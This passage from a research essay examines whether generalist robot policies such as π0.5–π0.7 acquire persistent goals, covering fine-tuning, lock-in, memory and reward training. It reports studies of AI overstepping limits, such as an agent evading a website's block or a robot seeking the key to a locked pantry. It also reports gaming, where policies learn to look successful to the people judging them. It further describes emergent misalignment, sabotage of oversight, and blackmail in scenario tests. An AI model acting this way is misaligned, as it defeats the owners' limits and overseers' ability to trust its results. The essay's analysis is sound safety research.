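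Their policy already succeeded in 56% to 83% of attempts at the training tasks, so it had less to learn than π0.5 did on the real arms. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always prevent forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting in vision-language models trained with it on a series of varied reasoning tasks.

Hu and colleagues also tried a modular design that adds separate weights for each task. This caused no forgetting, and on LIBERO-Spatial it did almost as well on the trained tasks as the shared adapter (79.6% success versus 81.2%). But it brought no improvement on other tasks, where the shared adapter gained 5.6 points. Developers can therefore make a generalist policy behave more like a set of separate services, but they lose some transfer between tasks.

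### Merging separately trained copies

Another test of modularity is to fine-tune several copies of a policy on different tasks and then combine them. In the simplest method, θ₀ stands for the original weights and θᵢ for the weights of the copy trained on task i:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

The coefficient λᵢ sets how much of each copy's change to keep. If each task's changes affected only that task, setting every λᵢ to 1 would give a policy with all the new skills.

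In practice, the changes interfere when fine-tuned copies of a policy are merged. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) found that copies merge better if fine-tuning preserves their shared representation of actions. Some interference remained, and the paper's method limits it by merging sparsely and taking context into account.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges a robot policy with the vision-language model it came from, because learning to control a robot damages the model's language abilities. The method splits the change in the weights into many directions and learns how much of each to keep. This fine adjustment would probably be unnecessary if movement and language used separate parts of the network.

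### Lost responsiveness

Fine-tuning can also leave a skill intact but make it harder to redirect. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single version of each task, then changed the instruction while keeping the scene the same. A policy that had learned to stack a blue block on a green one still did so when told to put the green block on the blue one. They call this lock-in. The new task requires the same stacking skill, so the policy had lost the ability to apply it as instructed.

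Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a common remedy for forgetting, did not help much. In seven tests with new instructions, the merged policy succeeded in only 12 of 140 trials. It did better when the instruction stayed the same and the objects moved, succeeding in 24 of 40 trials.

Huang, Shao and colleagues had more success with two other measures. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes to the part of the network that processes images. At run time, they exaggerated the effect of the new instruction relative to the trained one, whereas Fang and colleagues had exaggerated it relative to no instruction. This raised the score to 106 of 140 without any demonstrations of the new tasks.

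With only the penalty on visual changes, the policy succeeded in 50 of 60 trials where the instruction named a different object or colour, but in none of the 80 where it named a different location, such as the left cup instead of the right. With the run-time correction added, it succeeded in 51 of those 80. The fine-tuned network must still have distinguished left from right, but too weakly to overcome the trained movement.

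As with the default tasks on LIBERO, a habit explains lock-in as well as a goal does, because the demonstrations showed only one version of each task. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a similar effect in scenes with a single object, where fine-tuning on actions led to "almost unconditional grasping behavior".

### Corrections that spread to other tasks

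Retraining can cause side effects even if the original weights stay fixed. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, started with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned all 130 LIBERO tasks. They froze the model and added a small module that changes the model's proposed movements before the robot carries them out. They trained the module by reinforcement learning on 2, 16 or 112 tasks, and tested it on 18 others.

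One type of module replaces the proposed movement but incurs a penalty for departing from it, a second adds a correction under the same penalty, and a third adds a correction within fixed limits. The table compares their success rates on the 18 other tasks. Without a module, the policy succeeded in 23% to 24% of episodes on those tasks.

| Type of module | Trained on 2 tasks (%) | 16 tasks (%) | 112 tasks (%) |
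|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the movement, with penalty | 5.44 | 40.28 | 57.56 |
| Adds a correction, with penalty | 19.72 | 45.06 | 53.67 |
| Adds a correction, within limits | 1.00 | 23.11 | 50.00 |

After training on two tasks, the module that replaces the movement succeeded in 87% of episodes on those tasks but cut success on the others from 23.00% to 5.44%. With more training tasks, all three types of module became helpful. The gains are smaller than they look, because the experiment made the original policy carry out five steps at a time. With its usual eight, the original policy succeeded in about 41% of episodes.

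The policy's original weights were frozen in these experiments, so switching off the module would restore its old behaviour. The results therefore reflect the module's corrections, not changes to the shared weights. Those corrections affect other tasks because the module acts on every task and its output barely depends on the instruction. When Huang, Lin and colleagues gave the 112-task modules the instruction for a different task, success changed by less than two percentage points.

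They found the same problem with another policy in a different simulator. A module trained on four tasks raised the success rate on those tasks from 74.6% to 84.1% but lowered it on 12 others from 71.0% to 25.2%. Even a separate module can be used to improve one service at a time only if something switches it off for the other tasks.

### Changed dispositions in language models

The best evidence on whether retraining can change a general disposition comes from language models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) recounts that the models then misbehaved on a broad range of prompts unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because the models had acquired a tendency that appeared across different tasks.

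*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice in several fields. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became misaligned after learning to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. Training on correct advice had no such effect, so the misalignment depended on the content of the advice, not just on further training.

One explanation is that training on bad advice makes the model adopt a different character. Giving harmful advice only about cars requires the network to learn an exception, whereas a generally harmful character would give that advice anyway. This fits later experiments, also described in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, in which narrow misalignment was harder to learn and less stable than general misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the effects of earlier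 alignment training. On that account, the model loses a restraint that many tasks shared and need not acquire a new character.

Retraining on one task does not always cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features*, training on models' attempts to cheat at real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not produce broad misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* used artificial records of tool use and found more misbehaviour when models acted as agents, but none on broader tests. It also notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so an experiment needs a comparison model fine-tuned on harmless data.

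Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples had been enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly fast recovery in their own experiments, but it largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. The internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently match the models' behaviour.

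Training for good character has had equally uneven results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

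Training the model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best training on examples close to the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, where training on the close examples did not reduce misbehaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These materials did not resemble the tests, so the model had learned something more general than a response to one kind of prompt.

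But the character depended partly on the prompt. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved far more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the other names made the model fall back on what it had learned about AIs before its safety training. The simulator view predicts this better than the idea that the network has a single character.

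Other attempts have failed to generalise. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs did not substantially change its behaviour in realistic chat and agent tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Language models can thus have dispositions that extend across tasks, but developers cannot count on a new disposition spreading to other tasks, or on an unwanted one staying confined to the task where it arose.

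### A test for robots

No published study seems to have tested whether narrow retraining changes a robot policy's dispositions on unrelated tasks. The closest, *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), found that narrow harmful training caused broad misalignment in vision-language models. Robot policies start from such models, but learning to control a robot may remove some of the original model's character along with its language abilities.

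Experimenters could fine-tune one copy of π0.7 on careless demonstrations of dishwashing and another on an equal number of careful ones. Both copies would then fold laundry, pack boxes and tidy a desk. The experimenters would need to confirm that each copy could still do these jobs and follow instructions, because forgetting or lock-in might otherwise be mistaken for carelessness.

The experimenters would also have to decide what counts as careless. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes bad plans from bad actions, such as crushing a bag of crisps while picking it up as planned. It also treats a mismatch between a robot's reasoning and its actions as a separate problem. π0.7's arm movements come without a written explanation, so the experimenters would mostly have to judge the actions.

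Rough movements alone would be weak evidence, since the arms might just have learned to move faster. The evidence would be stronger if the carelessly trained copy also put damp shirts on a dry pile or left a full cup at the edge of the desk, because these mistakes have little in common with rough dishwashing except carelessness. The experimenters could then vary the quality score in the prompt. If asking for quality 5 removed the carelessness, the prompt would still be selecting the character. Carelessness that persisted across jobs and at every quality setting would be much better evidence that the weights contained one character.

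## What persists between episodes in deployed systems

A persistent goal could be stored outside the policy network, in a memory of past events, a list of jobs or a standing instruction. It might also end up in the policy's weights, because developers may train the next version on recordings of the robot's work.

The simplest systems retain nothing, even within an episode. π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, normally acts on the current camera images alone. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) had a person put an object in one of four drawers and then asked π0.6 to find it. The policy succeeded 25% of the time, no better than chance. When it had to count scoops of coffee, it could only guess whether another was due and was right half the time.

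### One kitchen job, step by step

Torne and colleagues gave π0.6 a memory that lets it work on one job for up to fifteen minutes. In a demonstration of this system, Physical Intelligence asked a robot to get out the supplies for a recipe. The robot had to take the lid off a pot, put the pot in the sink, fetch potatoes, milk and butter from the fridge, and get a masher from a drawer. The request specified where each item was and where it should go.

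The system has a high-level policy that chooses subtasks and a low-level policy that moves the arms. With g for the request, s for the subtask, m for the memory and m′ for the updated memory,

π(a, s, m′ | o, m, g) ≈ π_high(s, m′ | o, m, g) · π_low(a | o, s, g)

Suppose the robot has just put the pot in the sink. The memory is a short text, which might now read "I put the lid on the counter and the pot in the sink." The high-level policy takes in this text, the request and the current images, and outputs the next subtask, perhaps "open the fridge". The low-level policy takes in the request, the subtask and several seconds of video, and outputs movements. Once the fridge is open, the high-level policy adds this to the memory and chooses another subtask.

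π0.7 works in much the same way, but it can also use generated images of the next subgoal. According to Ai and colleagues, the image generator receives the camera images, the subtask and the labels for speed and quality. It does not receive the overall request, so nothing in its input connects the open fridge with a recipe. The developers choose the labels, and the user doesn't have to mention them. For each task they ask for an episode as short as the fastest 15% of the recordings.

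| Component | What it holds during the job | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The overall goal | Nothing, once a new request replaces it |
| High-level policy | The current subtask | Its weights |
| Memory | The steps completed so far | Nothing, unless the software saves it |
| Image generator | A picture of the scene a few seconds ahead | Its weights |
| Low-level policy | The next second or so of movement | Its weights |

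In the formula, g appears only as an input. The system reads the request but never writes one, so it cannot directly set its own next job. It does write the memory and read it back later, so it could in principle leave itself an instruction there, but its training makes this unlikely. To produce examples of good memories, Torne and colleagues had a language model summarise the completed subtasks and keep only what later steps would need. The memories are therefore records of progress. Their first-person wording comes from these examples and is not evidence of a self.

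Torne and colleagues expect the robot to close the fridge, drawers and cabinets it has opened, both when it sets up a recipe and when it cleans a kitchen, although the published request doesn't mention this. This resembles the earlier example of the robot that shuts the kitchen door whatever its instructions. The behavior most likely comes from the demonstrations, in which people presumably closed what they had opened. The memory helps by keeping track of which doors are still open. Jamming the fridge door would help show whether the robot has an aim, such as keeping the food cold, or only a habit.

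Memory also lets a policy with fixed weights learn a little within an episode, as Shah suggested when objecting to Drexler's framework. With some fridges, the policy can't see which way the door opens. Without memory, π0.6 kept repeating the same failed attempt, while the version with memory was much better at switching to another method. Torne and colleagues trained the version with memory on recordings in which a failure came before the correct movement, so it learned from people how to adapt. It keeps what it learns about a particular fridge only as long as it keeps the video, which covered at most 54 seconds in their experiments. They leave memory that outlasts an episode to future work, and suggest that it might eventually span weeks, months or years.

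### Memory across instructions

In a smaller experiment, memory did survive a change of instruction. Sridhar, Pan and colleagues (*MemER*, 2025) hid three to five toys in three bins that the robot could see into only from above. They asked for three toys, one at a time, waiting until the robot had tried to retrieve each one before asking for the next. A robot that had noticed the second toy while searching for the first could go straight to the right bin.

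The robot used π0.5 for its movements and a separate vision-language model as its high-level policy. About once a second, the high-level policy received the last eight frames of video, selected a subtask and nominated any frames worth keeping. The software grouped nominations that were close together in time and kept the middle one from each group, so a long look into a bin left a single frame in memory. In practice the memory held at most eight frames, which the high-level policy received along with the recent video.

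Sridhar and colleagues compared several kinds of memory by having a robot look for three toys in each of 20 trials. They also had it put exact numbers of scoops of two ingredients into bowls, and added up the errors.

| What the high-level policy could use | Toys found (of 60) | Toys found by the best route (of 60) | Scoops too many or too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 32 | 25 | 61 |
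| Last 8 frames | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Last 32 frames | 47 | 41 | 12 |
| Last 8 frames and stored pictures | 59 | 57 | 1 |
| The same, plus the text of past subtasks | 59 | 49 | 13 |
| A person choosing the subtasks | 58 | 58 | 0 |

With the stored pictures, the robot performed about as well as one whose subtasks came from a person. The pictures contained information the robot could use for any later request, but they contained no requests. For example, a picture of a toy rabbit in a bin helps only if the next instruction is to find the rabbit. In this experiment, more memory made the robot better at following its current instruction.

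With the text of past subtasks added to its memory, the robot found as many toys but took more unnecessary detours, and its counting errors rose from 1 to 13. Sridhar and colleagues think the high-level policy relied too heavily on the latest subtask in its memory, even when that subtask no longer matched the camera images. Old instructions in memory can therefore affect what a robot does now, although here they seem to have caused errors rather than made the robot keep pursuing an earlier goal.

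Torne and colleagues ran into a related problem when they stored every past subtask as text. If the robot failed to pick up a bowl three times, "pick up bowl" appeared three times in its memory, a pattern that was rare in the demonstrations, and performance suffered. Their summaries avoid this by omitting failed attempts. Sridhar and colleagues' system cannot delete stored pictures, which could cause trouble over hours of work. If someone moved the rabbit between two requests, the robot might well go to the old bin first.

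### Long shifts

Some robots now do the same job for a whole day, which can look like the pursuit of a lasting goal. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes a version of π0.6 that made espresso for 13 hours straight. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes a report from Ultra, a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models. Ultra had a robot pack customer orders in a warehouse for a full shift, and it worked without human help 96.4% of the time.

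A policy can pack a thousand parcels in a thousand separate episodes without a persistent goal, if the software gives it the same prompt for every order. The goal of getting through the day's orders then belongs to the warehouse and its order list. Ultra also breaks its jobs into subtasks so that the robot can fit different customers' workflows, which leaves even more of the planning outside the policy.

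One could check this by changing the prompt halfway through the shift. A policy that takes its goal from the order list should switch to the new job at once, while one that had acquired a goal of packing parcels might go back to packing them. The new prompt would have to contain a clear instruction, because many policies continue a familiar task when the prompt is empty.

### How experience returns to the weights

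A robot's experience changes its policy only when developers retrain it. π∗0.6 is a good example, because it learns from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. Amin and colleagues let the robot try a task many times, sometimes with an operator who took over to correct mistakes. People then judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the judgement determined the reward r at each step:

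- r = 0 at the last step of a successful attempt
- r = −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number
- r = −1 at every other step

An attempt that succeeds after 3,000 steps (one minute at 50 steps a second) scores −3,000. A faster success scores higher, and any failure scores very low.

A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images and the instruction. The developers use it to work out whether each action helped. The advantage of an action is

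A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(o after N steps) − V(o now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 1,000 steps to fold. Fifty steps later, it predicts 900 more. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the later prediction were 980, the advantage would be −30, perhaps because the robot had dropped a sleeve.

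The policy trains by imitation on all the recordings, good and bad, rather than receiving these numbers as rewards. The prompt includes "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeded a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. During deployment, the prompt includes "Advantage: positive". The method resembles the quality labels in π0.7, with a value function supplying the label for each action.

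Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a simpler laundry task, successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any human corrections. Amin and colleagues also used the method to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

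The recordings accumulated from round to round, but the weights did not. At the start of each round, Amin and colleagues retrained the original pretrained policy on all the recordings so far, because this prevented the policy from drifting over several rounds. The espresso-making policy of the second round is therefore not a further-trained version of the one from the first. An odd aim that arose in the first round could carry over to the second only if it left traces in the recorded behaviour.

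Developers can then train a general model on the same recordings, as they did with π0.7, which learned from π∗0.6's practice. A person's spoken guidance can also change the weights, as it did when Ai and colleagues fine-tuned the high-level policy on their coaching for the air fryer.

Customers' robots also supply training data. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, compared versions of π0.6 pretrained with and without Weave's recordings. The version pretrained with them had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps and needed 50% fewer human interventions. At Ultra, a person steps in when the robot gets stuck, and recordings of these interventions help improve the next model.

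This is close to Drexler's picture of software that learns from pooled data and receives central upgrades. A robot can benefit from experience it didn't have itself, and its own history has no special influence on its weights. But Weave's figures show only that a company's recordings helped its own robots, not whether the laundry data helped other robots pack parcels. Pooling could also spread bad habits, since a quirk in one customer's recordings might appear in the next model that all customers receive.

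### Whether rewards could create a lasting aim

Much of the argument that Gato and π0.7 have no goal in their weights depends on their having learned by imitation. Reward training weakens that argument because the outcomes of the policy's own actions help determine what it learns.

The reward for π∗0.6 does little to encourage a lasting aim directly, because it covers only one attempt at one task. A robot that wiped the table for the next job would receive no reward for it and would lose a point for each step the wiping took. People also reset the scene between attempts. Amin and colleagues suggest automating these resets in future, and how a robot left the table would then affect its next attempt. Even so, training would encourage the policy to prepare for that attempt only if the reward covered several attempts together, such as all the boxes built in a shift.

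On the other hand, every π∗0.6 task uses the same reward formula, whereas Gato's specialists did not share one. A general tendency to hurry, or to satisfy the people who judge the attempts, would therefore increase reward in all the tasks. If the judges missed a sleeve tucked untidily under a shirt, training would favour tucking it there. A policy that had learned to look successful under any prompt would have a persistent goal by the definition used here, even though no one had asked for it.

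Both tendencies might depend on the words "Advantage: positive" in the prompt. A simple test would be to prompt π∗0.6 with "Advantage: negative" instead. If it still worked about as fast and as neatly, the tendency to do well would be in the weights rather than the prompt.

Training on many tasks at once might favour general tendencies more strongly. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, pooled a policy's attempts at many tasks and updated one set of weights from all of them. The quantity they wanted to maximise was

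J(π) = average over tasks g of V(g)

where V(g) is the total reward that the policy can expect on task g. This is a single number, but it implies no common aim, because the reward for each task still depends on the prompt, just as in the utility function built from ten unrelated policies.

The policy also got better at tasks it had not practised, and improved more as the number and variety of training tasks grew. These gains were much larger with methods that learned a value function than with imitation of successful attempts alone. Reward training evidently changed something that many tasks share, perhaps a skill, such as a more reliable grasp, or a stronger general tendency to finish whatever the prompt specifies. Success rates don't show which, but neither would be a goal with content of its own.

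There appears to be no direct evidence that reward training has given a robot policy an aim that outlasts its prompt. This is weak reassurance, because Amin and colleagues measured success and speed, and an aim that didn't interfere with the assigned tasks would not have changed either. A better experiment would use reward to train one copy of a policy to assemble boxes and imitation to train another, until both were equally good at it. The experimenters would then ask each copy to flatten the boxes. If the reward-trained copy kept reassembling them, and found new ways to do so when the usual one was blocked, that would be evidence of a lasting aim. If it only repeated its old movements, lock-in would be the better explanation.

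### Robot policies as a commercial service

The models that Physical Intelligence opened to outside developers in October 2026 are services in the ordinary sense. A customer's fine-tuned model runs behind what the company calls a hosted gateway, so the robot sends its camera images to a data centre and receives movements back. Most of the early applications, from Japan to Switzerland, worked this way, and some had network connection problems.

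The customer decides what the robot will be used for. Developers collect demonstrations, train a model and use its failures to decide what to record next. Almond, an early customer, spent four days on this cycle before its robot could smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Between jobs, the fine-tuned model remains available through the gateway, and Physical Intelligence can update the general models behind the service.

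Central hosting makes some kinds of persistence easier to control. A company that runs the weights on its own servers could withdraw a faulty version without visiting its customers' warehouses. But the commercial arrangement is not evidence about what goes on inside the network. Customers could rent a policy with a hidden aim on the same terms, and they might not notice as long as it did its tasks well.

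### Overreach within a single task

A system can also do harm with a goal that comes only from its prompt. Suppose someone prompts a language-model agent to collect records from a website, and the site blocks it. The agent might look for a way around the restriction instead of stopping.

This behaviour does not require an aim that lasts from one episode to the next. The prompt supplies a goal, the system pursues it by means the user would have ruled out, and the goal may not last beyond the task. A prompt may specify a goal without setting the limits on resources and side effects that Drexler wanted.

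The layered robots described above could fail in the same way, since their high-level policy is also built on a vision-language model. If the butter were in a locked pantry, a capable planner might add "find the key" to its subtasks, even though the owner had locked the pantry for a reason. A person reading the subtasks could catch this, but a robot that works alone for fifteen minutes may have no one reading them, and clearing its memory after the job would be too late to prevent the mistake.
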